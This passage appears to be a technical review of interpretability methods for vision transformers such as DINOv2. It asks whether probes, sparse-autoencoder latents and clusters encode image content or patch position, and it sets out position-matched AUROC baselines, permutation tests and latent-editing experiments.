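The probe's errors on objects of the same class give better evidence that it uses content. In both DINOv2 and DINOv3, it mistook two objects of the same class for one object 12 to 13 points more often than it did two objects of different classes. The gap was still 12.6 points when Singal compared pairs at matching distances, so distance cannot explain it. A classifier based only on the cosine similarity of the two vectors showed a gap about half that size or less.

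Matching can also remove an apparent effect. Partly hidden objects seemed to hold together 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but in ADE20K they also tend to be larger and more central. After Singal matched objects by size, the difference shrank to 0.3 points in DINOv3 and reversed to −1.3 in DINOv2.

### Depth

Depth labels also correlate with position, especially indoors, where the bottom of a photograph usually shows the nearby floor. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) used linear probes to predict the average depth of each patch in indoor photographs from the features of a ViT-B/16 trained on image labels. At layer 8, the probe's average error was 0.875 metres.

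Sanghavi also trained the same probes on a ViT with random weights. Their best error was about 1.07 metres, which is better than always predicting the average depth. Sanghavi attributes this to the positional encoding, which even an untrained model adds to its patch vectors. Training the ViT reduced the error from about 1.07 to 0.875 metres, or 18%, though the paper gives the reduction as 23%.

A random network is a poor substitute for a position-only predictor, because its patch vectors also contain scrambled image content. In Sanghavi's second task, finding patches that contain an object boundary, the probe's average precision (how well it ranks boundary patches above others) was 0.39 at the input of the random network and about 0.60 from layer 3 onward. The positional embedding was already present at the input, so the rise probably came from the random layers mixing image content.

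The random network could also understate how well position alone predicts depth, because its probe has to find the position signal among the image content. Averaging the depth at each of the 196 patch positions across the training photographs would measure this directly. Sanghavi's and Singal's studies don't include such a predictor, but the study by Li and colleagues seems to include one, which scored 77.16%.

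Sanghavi also removed from every patch vector the single direction w that the depth probe uses, and the error rose by up to 165%. A large rise was almost unavoidable, because once w is removed, w·x is zero for every patch and the probe outputs the same constant b everywhere. The error rose by 153% even at the input, before any attention layer had combined information from different patches. As Sanghavi acknowledges, the experiment shows that the probe depends on w but leaves open whether the model uses depth. It also cannot separate a depth signal from a positional one, because w may capture both.

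Fel and colleagues recorded how the SAE latents most relevant to depth in DINOv2 responded to image changes such as blurring, warping and filtering. The latents fell into three main groups, with one responding to perspective lines, one to shading and one to changes in fine texture. None of these image changes alters a patch's place in the grid, so a purely positional latent should hardly react to them. DINOv2's depth signal therefore depends partly on content, though the experiment doesn't measure how much of a depth probe's accuracy comes from position.

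### Control tasks and what they control for

Research on language models has a standard check on probes, the control task, from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the probe could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb without using anything the model represents about grammar. In the control task, each distinct word therefore receives a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A second probe learns these labels. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

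selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

If the second probe does nearly as well as the first, memorisation could explain the first probe's accuracy.

High selectivity can be misleading for patches if the control assigns random labels to inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the control in this looser way and treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. But random labels remove the label's link to the patch's position as well as to its content, so only the real probe can benefit from position.

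This example uses one patch from the top and one from the bottom of each of 100 photographs to show how much the choice of control matters. The top patch shows sky in 80 photographs and the bottom patch in 10. A probe for sky is right 90% of the time. The table compares that accuracy with the best a control probe could be expected to reach on new images.

| How the control labels are made | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
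|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all 200 labels together | 55% | 35 points |
| Give each place one random label, the same in every image | up to 100% | down to −10 points |
| Shuffle the labels among images, separately at each place | 85% | 5 points |

In the first row, the control probe can do no better than always answering "not sky", which is right for 110 of the 200 patches. In the last row, each place keeps its share of sky labels, so the control probe can learn to answer "sky" at the top and "not sky" at the bottom. This is right for 170 patches, 80 at the top and 90 at the bottom. Position thus accounts for 30 of the 35 points by which the real probe beats the first control.

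The middle row applies Hewitt and Liang's idea most literally, with positions in place of words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, which has to guess on words it has not seen. With patches it would never have to guess, because a grid has few positions and all of them appear in the training images.

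This control also behaves differently from layer to layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were given vectors from a randomly initialised language model, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In a ViT, random labels for places are easy to learn from early layers, where a probe can identify the exact place. They are hard to learn from DINOv2's last layers, because a linear probe there can produce only gradual changes across the image, while random labels change abruptly from place to place. Selectivity would therefore rise with depth even if the real probe used no more content than in earlier layers. The control would also fail to account for the top-to-bottom slope that helps the real probe identify sky.

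Work on language models already uses controls that preserve the effect of position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from a model's internal states at different points in its reasoning. Success rates differ by position, so the study builds its controls by shuffling the labels among the states at each position. Measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

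*Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes after swapping entire label sequences between examples. On Dyck, a bracket-matching task, these probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, close to the 0.2423 accuracy that position alone gives. The real probes scored 1.000, so position explains very little of their success. The same method would work for images if each photograph received another photograph's sky labels. Unlike shuffling labels separately at each position, this would keep the labels of neighbouring patches together.

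Even a simple probe needs such a control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy, because they had less capacity to memorise. But a linear probe needs only one direction in the features to learn that sky is usually near the top of the image.

### Clusters fixed at one place

Clustering uses no labels to direct it towards sky or depth, but it can still sort patches by position. The usual method, k-means, assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The result depends on distances between whole vectors, including differences due to position.

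Suppose position and content lie in perpendicular directions, so their squared differences add. Two sky patches at opposite ends of the top row differ by 1 in content and 3 in position, so their squared distance is 1² + 3² = 10. A sky patch and a ceiling patch at the same place in two photographs differ by 2 in content and 0 in position, so their squared distance is 4. K-means would group the sky patch with the ceiling patch before it grouped the two sky patches.

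In *Franca*, a paper that introduces an open-source vision model of the same name, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in DINOv2. They assigned patches from COCO photographs to about 65,000 k-means clusters. They then computed the entropy of the patch locations in each cluster, as Fel and colleagues did for the footprints of latents. The maximum entropy on a 16 × 16 grid is 8 bits. Many clusters had low entropy and were centred on a fixed location. A first look at DINOv3 suggested that it has a similar bias.

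The large number of clusters probably contributes. On a 16 × 16 grid, 65,000 clusters amount to about 250 per position, so k-means can form separate clusters for the same content at different positions. With only a hundred clusters, it would have to merge many of these clusters.

Image composition could explain some of the low entropy, since a cluster of sky patches will mostly lie in the upper part of the grid. It is a less convincing explanation for a cluster fixed at one place, because sky usually covers many patches. Entropy also rose after Venkataramanan and colleagues removed the directions that best predicted a patch's coordinates, which is consistent with a positional cause. This isn't conclusive, because a direction that predicts height in the image may also distinguish sky from ground.

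Cluster size also affects the measure. A cluster of 20 patches cannot have an entropy above log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, however little its members depend on position. Clusters would average 20 patches if the patches came from COCO's 5,000 validation images on a 16 × 16 grid, and about 465 with the 118,000 training images, which is large enough to reach the full 8 bits. Randomly assigning the same patches to clusters of the same sizes would show how much entropy to expect without any positional preference.

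These clusters require only approximate position, since a cluster centred on one location may include patches from neighbouring ones. They can therefore be consistent with the finding by Fel and colleagues that a patch's exact position becomes hard to read in DINOv2's later layers. The models may also differ, since Fel and colleagues studied a DINOv2 with register tokens, while Venkataramanan and colleagues mainly compare against the version without them.

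Position can also inflate scores that seem to measure the meaning of clusters. Researchers often match each cluster to a labelled class and measure how well the two overlap. A cluster that always covers the bottom of the image could score well as "road". Clustering patches by their coordinates alone and scoring the result in the same way would show how high a score is possible without any image content.

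### Smooth colours in feature maps

Colour pictures of patch vectors usually come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which an image's patch vectors vary most. Each patch's values along the first three directions set its red, green and blue levels. For DINOv2, the colours tend to change smoothly within an object and shift at its outline, which people take as a sign that the model has divided the scene into meaningful parts.

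Under the heading "Just Position?", Fel and colleagues considered whether the colours might mostly reflect the patches' coordinates, since position also varies smoothly across an image. A component that encoded only position would appear as a gradient from one side of the image to the other and look much the same for every image.

Their tests on DINOv2, described earlier, counted against this explanation. Position matched only the third to fifth components, roughly, so at least two of the three colours mainly reflected something else. When they removed the directions that a linear classifier used to identify position, the colour map of a rabbit photograph still followed the animal's outline.

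The outline is more informative than the smoothness. If the similarity between patches depended only on the distance between them, the strongest principal components would be broad waves across the grid, whatever caused the similarity, and would not follow the shape of a rabbit. A map that traces the rabbit after position is removed is therefore good evidence of content, so the control supported the original interpretation here.

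The second test, though, was only a visual check on one model. The researchers did not measure how well the maps matched object outlines before and after the removal. Measuring this over many images would show whether position had contributed to the match. The removal also eliminates only the position information that a linear classifier can detect, so other traces of position could remain.

Fel and colleagues also point to the similar colours that matching parts receive in different photographs. In one example, they computed a single set of components for five pictures of snow leopards, and the animals' vectors lined up across the pictures. They describe the leopards as being in similar positions, so this example does not separate the effect of content from that of position. Moving one leopard to the other side of the frame would separate the two effects.

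## What is a position-matched baseline, and what does it show?

A position-matched baseline is a latent's activation on patches that have the same grid position as the patch being studied but different content. It can be measured with ordinary photographs. To find out whether a latent responds to sky, a researcher compares its activation on a sky patch with its activation on non-sky patches at the same position in other images. A latent that depends only on position has the same activation on all of these patches.

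Such a comparison is a position-matched baseline. The name is not a standard one, but the method is ordinary matching, as when medical researchers compare patients with healthy people of the same age. The split of a patch vector into parts shows what it achieves. For images n and m at the same place p,

x(n,p) − x(m,p) = [s(n) − s(m)] + [r(n,p) − r(m,p)].

The overall mean μ and the positional component a(p) cancel.

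A position-matched baseline would be of little use if position were encoded differently in every image. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a regression to predict patch coordinates from patch features in one microscope image. For a small DINOv2, R² was 0.80 on other patches of the same image, 0.59 on a different microscope image and 0.49 on a photograph of a texture. Much of the positional signal is therefore shared across images. The drop on other images may come from gradients specific to the first image, or from positional effects that vary with content, which position matching does not remove.

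*INSID3* (2026) found a shared signal another way, by measuring the similarity between the vector at a marked point in one image and every patch of a second image. In DINOv3, the similarity maps showed strong responses tied to the point's coordinates. The effect was much weaker in DINOv2.

### Two latents with similar scores

In the earlier control-task example, 80 of the 100 top patches and 10 of the 100 bottom patches show sky, so there are 90 sky patches and 110 others. Latent A has an activation of 1 on every top patch and 0 on every bottom patch. Latent B has an activation of 1 on 90% of sky patches and 5% of other patches in each row.

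Latent A fires on 100 patches, and 80 of them show sky, so its precision is 80%. There are 90 sky patches in total, so its recall is 89%. Someone who saw only these two numbers could reasonably call it a sky latent.

Another common score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *ROCnReg* (Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio, 2020), a paper on software for evaluating medical tests, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher test result than a randomly chosen healthy person. For a latent, it is the probability that a random sky patch has a higher activation than a random patch without sky, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5.

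Pairing each of the 90 sky patches with each of the 110 other patches gives 9,900 pairs. In 80 × 90 = 7,200 of them, the sky patch is at the top and the other patch is at the bottom, so latent A is higher on the sky patch. In 10 × 20 = 200 pairs, the positions are reversed and latent A is lower on the sky patch. The other 2,500 pairs come from the same row and are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (7,200 + 1,250) / 9,900 = 0.85. All of the latent's success comes from pairs with one patch at the top and one at the bottom.

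| Score for sky | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 94% |
| Recall | 89% | 90% |
| AUROC, all patches | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, top row only | 0.5 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, bottom row only | 0.5 | 0.925 |

Within a single row, latent A cannot tell sky from anything else, while latent B does as well as before.

A quarter of the pairs in this example come from the same row. On a 14 × 14 grid, if sky were equally common everywhere, only one pair in 196 would compare patches at the same position, so nearly all the comparisons in an ordinary AUROC over patches are between different positions.

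### The procedure

1. Label each patch as having the property or not, and record its place in the grid. Leave out unclear cases, such as patches that are half sky.
2. Group the patches by place. Set aside any place where all patches have the property or none do, and note how many patches this excludes.
3. Compute the latent's AUROC at each remaining place.
4. Average these scores, with stated weights.
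5. Shuffle the labels among images, separately at each place, and repeat steps 3 and 4. A thousand or so shuffles give the range of scores to expect if the latent's activation has no link to the property beyond position.

Steps 3 and 4 correspond to the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Janes and Pepe introduced for medical tests in 2009. As Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio explain, it averages the separate curves for each value of a covariate, such as age, and weights them by how many patients have that value. Here the covariate is place, and the weights are the shares of sky patches at each place, 80/90 for the top and 10/90 for the bottom. You can also get the same result by finding, for each sky patch, the share of non-sky patches at its place that have a lower activation (ties again count as half), then averaging these shares.

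The choice of weights matters when a latent works better in some places than in others. Suppose a latent has an AUROC of 0.9 in the top row and 0.5 in the bottom row. Weighting the rows by their number of sky patches gives 0.86, weighting by the number of pairs gives 0.76, and weighting them equally gives 0.70. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends reporting the separate curves when accuracy varies with the covariate, and the adjusted curve when it does not. For patches, the covariate is position, so the separate scores form a map of where the latent works.

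Matching can also help researchers choose the example patches from which people or language models name a latent. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model proposes a name after reading captions of patches alongside the latent's activations. One printed prompt lists a patch of grass with an activation of 5 and a patch of cloudy sky with an activation of 6, without their positions. A language model can't recognise a positional latent from such a list. The researcher could add patches from the same positions that don't activate the latent. For latent A, the researcher would find no such patches, which would reveal the problem.

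### Shuffling labels within places

The shuffle in step 5 is a local permutation test, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) describe in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Its null hypothesis is that activation and label are independent once the position is known. If so, swapping labels between images at the same position does not change the distribution of the data. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. A researcher who rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is at most 5% will wrongly reject it at most 5% of the time, for any data distribution and any choice of score, provided the samples are independent.

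For latent A, every shuffle gives a score of 0.5, the same as the real labels, so the p-value is 1. For latent B in the top row, most shuffles give scores between 0.39 and 0.61, far below the real score of 0.925.

The test needs repeated values of the confounder, because labels can only move between samples that share a value. Position meets this requirement because every image has the same grid positions, but a confounder such as brightness takes a slightly different value on almost every patch. For continuous confounders, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a test that is valid for every possible distribution can do no better than random guessing, so some assumption is necessary. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, use an estimate of how one variable depends on the confounders and favour shuffles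 that are more likely under that estimate. The test's actual error rate gets closer to its stated rate as the estimate improves.

Independence is a harder condition to meet, because patches from the same photograph tend to resemble each other. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) notes this problem with one of its own probes, which it tested on 7,290 patches from only 10 images, and puts the effective sample size closer to 10.

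The error can be large. Suppose the 14 top-row patches of each photograph either all show sky or all show something else, and the latent has the same activation on all 14. Shuffling the labels separately at each position treats these patches as 14 independent observations, which makes the range of chance scores √14 ≈ 3.7 times too narrow. The shuffle suggested earlier for probes avoids this error by giving each photograph the whole label map of another.

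*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used this kind of shuffle in training. It fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on maps of where people had looked in each image, and trained a control model the same way but with each image paired with a different image's map. The control could learn that people tend to look near the centre, but not what they look at in a particular picture. Any advantage of the first model over the control must come from the match between maps and images.

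### Differences between whole images

Matching patches by position leaves the term s(n) − s(m) in the formula above. Suppose a latent fires on every patch of every outdoor photograph. At the top of the grid, nearly all sky patches come from outdoor photographs, while many of the non-sky patches come from indoor ones. The latent will score well above 0.5 at each position, even though it does not distinguish sky from a tree in the same photograph.

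Comparing sky with other patches in one photograph would remove this effect but bring back the effect of position. Two images and two places together remove both:

[x(n,p) − x(m,p)] − [x(n,q) − x(m,q)].

Only the r terms remain. Suppose the patch at place p in image n shows sky and the other three patches do not. If only image n is an outdoor photograph, the outdoor latent gives (1 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 0. If only p is in the top row, a top-row latent gives (1 − 1) − (0 − 0) = 0. A sky latent gives (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1.

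### Moving the same content to a new place

If a latent depends only on content, its activation should move when the content moves. This property is a form of equivariance, which *EQ-VAE* (2025) examines in image autoencoders. In symbols,

E(τ(x)) = τ(E(x)),

where x is the image, E is the encoder and τ is a change such as a shift or a rotation. For a shift of one column to the right, an activation that was in column 5 should appear in column 6.

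*Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization* (2026) applied a shift test to STELLAR, a model that stores what an image shows in one matrix and where it appears in another. As the image shifted, the first matrix stayed almost constant and the second changed continuously.

A simple way to run the test on an ordinary ViT is to cut two overlapping crops from a larger photograph, offset by a whole number of patch widths. Apart from a strip at the edge, every patch in the first crop appears in the second with the same pixels but in a different position. An offset of half a patch would divide objects differently and change the content of every patch. With a vertical offset, latent A stays in the top row and latent B moves with the sky.

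The shift must also be large enough for the latent being tested. If a position latent fires on the left half of a 14 × 14 grid, moving the image by one column changes its activation on the content of only 14 patches, or 7% of the grid, so it could be mistaken for a content latent. A shift of half the grid would show that it depends on position.

Larger shifts change the context more, because one side of the scene leaves the frame and new material enters. Padding the image with black keeps the whole scene in view, but the border of the black band might act as a false edge. That would be a problem for models with rotary encoding, which get much of their information about absolute position from the edge of the image.

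Pawlowsky and colleagues ran several of these tests on probes that label each part of a photograph with an object class. They trained the probes on features of ordinary photographs. To test them, they transformed a photograph, computed its features, reversed the transformation on the features and applied the probe. "Roll" means shifting the photograph so that the part that leaves one side of the frame re-enters on the other. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and true labels (mIoU, in per cent) on the VOC photographs.

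| Transformation | DINOv2 | DINOv2 fine-tuned without positional encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| Roll | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| Upside-down flip | 47.6 | 48.2 |
| Quarter turn | 45.6 | 43.6 |

The roll barely affected DINOv2, and the researchers conclude that its probe largely did not rely on position. They expect this when a probe learns from many images, but expect position to cause more trouble when labelled data are scarce. The VOC classes are objects such as dogs and buses, so a probe for sky or ground could well depend more on position.

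The flip lowered DINOv2's score by almost 29 points and the score of the model without positional encoding by more than 27. Rearranging the patches of the second model cannot change their vectors, so its whole drop must come from the pixels inside each patch being upside down. Most of DINOv2's drop probably has the same cause, so the size of the drop does not show that DINOv2 depends strongly on position.

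Flipping a photograph left to right keeps the content more natural, apart from text and a few other things. But it changes only the columns, so latent A would still fire in the same row. A latent for the centre of the image would pass every flip test because the centre doesn't move. Pawlowsky and colleagues mention a related limit in earlier work, where averaging features over flips and rotations failed to reduce biases that are symmetric about the centre.

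### Shuffled patches and averages

Random permutation at inference (RPI) completely breaks the link between content and position, so it can show that a latent fires at certain positions whatever they contain. It is less suited to showing that a latent represents sky. A model may recognise a plain blue patch as sky only from its surroundings, which shuffling removes. Latent B might therefore stop firing under RPI, even though it reliably distinguishes sky in intact photographs.

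Footprints like those of Fel and colleagues do not require altered images, but they cannot separate the two explanations, as the earlier "top row" and "sky" latents showed. Latent B's average activation is 0.73 at the top and 0.14 at the bottom.

Subtracting these averages from the activations is also a poor substitute for matching. It reduces latent A to zero everywhere, but it also lowers latent B's AUROC over all patches from 0.925 to 0.88. Before the subtraction, a top sky patch that latent B misses is tied with an ordinary bottom patch at 0. Afterward, the sky patch has a value of 0 − 0.73 = −0.73 and the bottom patch has 0 − 0.14 = −0.14, so the sky patch ranks lower. Comparing only patches at the same position avoids this distortion.

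| Control | Latent for the top row | Latent for sky | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place in other images | Equal activation with and without sky | Higher activation on sky | Differences between whole images remain |
| Shifted crop | Stays in the top row | Moves with the sky | Context changes |
| Upside-down flip | Stays in the top row | Moves to the bottom, if it recognises upside-down sky | Patch contents are upside down |
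| Shuffled patches | Fires in the top row on any content | Follows the sky patches, if it needs no context | Images are unnatural |
| Average at each place | High at the top | High at the top | Does not separate the two latents |

The coordinates-only predictor described earlier for probes is also useful here, because matching measures only how well a latent separates patches when position cannot help.

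### Does matching remove too much?

A model that uses a blue patch's height to help identify sky is using valid evidence, because sky is more common at the top of photographs. A comparison matched by position doesn't count this evidence in the model's favor.

Epidemiologists call a related problem overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) defines overadjustment bias as bias that grows when researchers adjust for a variable. That variable is usually a mediator, meaning that part of the cause's effect passes through it. In the paper's simulated example, education raises the risk of breast cancer by some routes but lowers it by reducing smoking. The total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking removes the protective route and raises the estimate to 13 points.

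Brightness can be a mediator in this sense, because sky makes a patch bright. Matching patches on brightness as well as position might therefore remove part of the latent's response to sky itself. Position isn't a mediator, because showing sky doesn't cause a patch to be at the top of the image.

Smit and colleagues also stress that overadjustment can be judged only in relation to the quantity a study is trying to estimate. This answers most of the objection for patches. The AUROC over all patches is the right score for measuring how well a latent finds sky in ordinary photographs, since position can legitimately contribute to that task. To test whether the latent responds to what the patch shows, the matched score is the right one. A latent that scores 0.95 over all patches and 0.85 on the matched score probably combines information about position and content, and reporting both scores makes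 that visible.

Matching can raise a score, so the objection is also wrong that it always lowers one. Suppose half the patches in each row show stripes. In the top row, a latent has an activation of 3 on striped patches and 2 on plain ones. In the bottom row, it has an activation of 1 on striped patches and 0 on plain ones. The latent separates striped from plain patches perfectly within each row, so the AUROC there is 1. Over all patches the AUROC is 0.75, because striped patches in the bottom row have lower activations than plain patches in the top row. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) proves a general version of this result. When the covariate has the same distribution in both groups and the separate ROC curves are concave (they bend only downwards), the adjusted curve is never below the pooled one.

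The within-place AUROC does not penalise a centre bias, unlike the shuffled AUC from eye-movement research. Adding a constant to a latent at all central patches leaves the ranking at each place unchanged, so the score stays the same.

### Places without both kinds of patch

The more serious problem is a lack of overlap. If no photograph in the dataset shows sky in the bottom row, we cannot tell from the data how the latent would respond to sky there. If 98 of 100 top patches show sky, the score at the top depends on the other two. Reports of a matched score should therefore state how many positions it covers and what share of the sky patches lie in them. A score based on 30% of sky patches may describe only unusual photographs, such as those with a low horizon or a window.

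Cropping can create some of the missing overlap. For example, enlarging the upper half of a landscape photograph to fill the grid may extend the sky to the bottom row.

Researchers can also group patch positions into coarse bands, such as three adjacent rows. More patches then share a group, but position still varies within each band. Suppose a band combines two rows of 100 patches, with 80 sky patches in the first row and 60 in the second, and a latent fires on every patch in the first row only. It fires on 80 of the 140 sky patches (57%) and 20 of the 60 others (33%), so it has an AUROC of 0.62 even though it depends on position alone.

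Shuffling labels freely within such bands is risky too. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a test with a nominal error rate of α can then have a true error rate of up to

α + Lh√(2n),

where h is the width of a band, L limits how fast the mix of labels can change from place to place, and n is the number of patches. The bound grows with n because a larger sample can detect smaller leftover effects of position. In the two-row example, Lh is about 0.16 and √(2n) is 20, so the bound exceeds 3 and guarantees nothing.

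It is safer to compute the score within bands but shuffle labels only between images at exactly the same position. The local permutation test works with any score, so the test stays valid. For the first-row latent, every shuffle gives 0.62, the same as the real score, so the real score no longer looks like evidence that the latent responds to sky.

### Reading a score near 0.5

A matched score near 0.5 does not by itself prove that a latent is positional. The sample may be too small. With 80 sky patches and 20 others at one place, a latent whose activations vary but are unrelated to sky will usually score between 0.36 and 0.64, so a real but modest response could easily go unnoticed. The latent may also respond to a property the labels do not capture, such as the horizon, or to sky only at places the test had to exclude.

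The case against latent A is stronger because the latent fires even when sky is absent, on all 20 of the top patches that show something else. If its true firing rate on such patches were below 86%, a run of 20 out of 20 would happen less than 5% of the time. If the crop were shifted so that the scene moved and the latent still fired at the top, that would confirm that it tracks position.

A high matched score rules out position as the only explanation, but blue colour, smooth texture or an outdoor setting could produce the same score as sky. To separate these possibilities, a researcher needs other patches at the same positions, such as a blue wall along the top of a room.

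## Does the model use the positional signal or only carry it?

Suppose a researcher has labelled a latent "sky", but it actually tracks the top row of the grid. If later layers use the latent, it is mislabelled but still part of the model's computation, and an account of how the model works has to include it. Otherwise, the account can leave it out. Finding position in the patch vectors does not show whether later layers use it, because a signal can stay in the residual stream without any layer using it.

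### Artefact or coordinates?

Yang and colleagues treat the positional pattern as noise. They start from the principle that an object's features should stay the same wherever it appears in the frame, and they show that the pattern spoils clusterings and similarity maps. They say that classification accuracy does not reveal these artefacts. They grant, however, that positional embeddings are important for various vision tasks.

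Mannes and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers with an absolute positional embedding (APE) depend on the positional coordinates that a small set of latents encodes.

The two views can be reconciled because they concern different depths. Yang and colleagues clean up the model's output, while Mannes and colleagues edit the vectors entering block 2, with ten blocks still to run. A ViT that classifies from its class token doesn't use the patch vectors after the last block. Any positional information left in them therefore can't affect classification, even if the model relied on position earlier, but it can still affect a segmentation probe trained on those vectors.

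### Giving patches the wrong coordinates

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at block 2 contain about 20 latents per model that fire in bands of rows or columns. Mannes and colleagues chose them only by where on the grid they fire, so their effect on accuracy was not built into the selection. The experiment leaves the photograph alone and changes these latents:

1. Run the photograph up to block 2 and compute the SAE's activations for every patch.
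2. Change the activations of the positional latents and leave all others as they are.
3. Rebuild the patch vectors from the latents and add back the SAE's error.
4. Run the remaining ten blocks and check the predicted class.

If zᵢ is the old activation of latent i, zᵢ′ the new one and dᵢ the latent's direction, the edited vector is

x′ = x + Σᵢ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ) dᵢ,

where the sum covers only the positional latents. With no edit the sum is zero and the model is exactly the original one.

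The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for the three APE models that have a classifier. The supervised model was tested on 5,000 images and the other two on 1,000 each.

| Edit at block 2, error added back | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Positional latents swapped with the same place in another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Positional latents swapped with another place in the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
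| Positional latents set to zero | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Positional latents set to their mean | 62.8 | 59.8 | 65.1 |
| Matched random latents set to zero | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

Replacing the latents with those from the same place in another image lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Replacing them with latents from another place in the same image lowers it by 24.8, 24.2 and 31.4 points more. On one photograph, the second swap changed the supervised model's answer from a coffee pot to a water jug. Before any swap, that model classified 54 of the first 64 test images correctly. It still got all 54 right after the same-place swap, but only 35 of them after the other-place swap.

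### What each control rules out

Adding the error back makes a large difference to accuracy. In the supervised model, replacing the patch vectors with their reconstructions lowers accuracy from 81.2% to 79.3%, even with no latents changed. Zeroing the positional latents gives 61.5% with the error added back, as in the table, but 50.3% without it, so losing the error along with the latents lowers accuracy by another 11 points.

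The same-place swap tests whether the latents also hold information about the picture. It replaces each patch's latent activations with those from the same position in an unrelated photograph, which removes any information they held about the original picture. Accuracy barely changes, so the classifier needs little or nothing from these latents besides position.

Swapping positional latents between images at the same place is a weak check on whether editing itself does harm. These latents fire in the same bands in every image, so the swap should barely change the vectors. Swapping in latents from a different place changes them a lot. Comparing the two swaps therefore mixes the effect of a wrong position with the effect of a larger disturbance.

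Zeroing other latents gives some idea of how much damage a bigger disturbance does, provided those latents are active. Latents drawn at random from the whole dictionary are an unfair comparison because they are rarely active. With 64 of the 3,840 latents active per token, 20 random latents include an average of 20 × 64/3,840 = 0.33 active ones, while 20 positional latents include roughly three to six.

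The matched random latents are a fairer control than latents drawn uniformly, because they fire about as often and as strongly as the positional ones. With the reconstruction error left out, zeroing a uniform draw lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points beyond the drop from reconstruction alone, while zeroing a matched draw lowered it by about 2 to 5. So active latents matter to the classifier even when they carry no positional information. With the error restored, zeroing the positional latents still lowered accuracy by 13.9 to 18.7 points more than zeroing a matched set.

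Setting the latents to their mean instead of zero lowers accuracy about as much. This addresses a separate concern, that zero is an unusual value for a latent that usually fires somewhere in the image. The mean is an ordinary value and is the same at every position.

Giving a patch another patch's coordinates also hurts more than removing its own, by 3 points in AugReg, 5 or 6 in the supervised model and 16 in SAM. We would expect this if later layers use the coordinates, but it isn't conclusive because the swap is again the larger edit. It removes the patch's own coordinates and also adds another's. If the removed and added components are perpendicular and equally long, the swap moves the vector √2 times as far as zeroing does. Shuffling the matched random latents among the patches of an image would be a closer control, but Mannes and colleagues only zeroed them.

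### A grid without the right picture

In the donor test described earlier, copying the first MLP's output from an unshuffled run of the supervised model into a shuffled one restored much of the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC). The accuracy figures from that test show that a grid-like layout can remain even when classification fails.

When the copied output came from the same photograph, SSDC in the middle of the network was 0.715 and accuracy was 48.3%. When it came from a different photograph, with each patch's output copied to the matching position, SSDC was 0.732 and accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Even the average output over many images, which represents no particular image, brought SSDC to 0.56.

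The restored layout is therefore positional, but the collapse to 0.6% is not evidence that the model needs position, because the MLP's output also carries content and the donor test supplied content from the wrong image. The same-place swap also imports activations from another image, but it barely reduces performance because the 20 or so latents it swaps hold position with very little content.

### Position that a probe can read but the model can't use

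The researchers also edited the positional embedding itself, which requires no SAE. Removing it from the four APE classifiers they tested, the three above and DeiT-III, lowered accuracy by 41 to 61 points. Rearranging the embeddings among the patch positions lowered it by 49 to 58 points, even though, as noted earlier, a probe can still read exact position afterwards. The later layers evidently depend on the particular position code they were trained with, so a different code does not work even when a probe can read it just as well.

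Results from the model trained with both a position embedding and rotary encoding (RoPE) support the same conclusion. Turning off the rotations raised the probe's accuracy at block 4 slightly, from 85.1% to 88.6%, but lowered classification accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that the model has what it needs to classify accurately.

Models with only RoPE also depend on position. Switching off every rotation lowered one ViT-B's accuracy from 84.6% to 38.8%. The model was never trained without rotations, which could contribute to the drop, but giving patches the rotations of other positions also lowered accuracy, to 33–34%, so missing rotations are not the whole explanation. The dependence is spread over many attention heads. In the otherwise intact ViT-B models, removing one head's rotations from the last six blocks lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

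### How far to trust the edits

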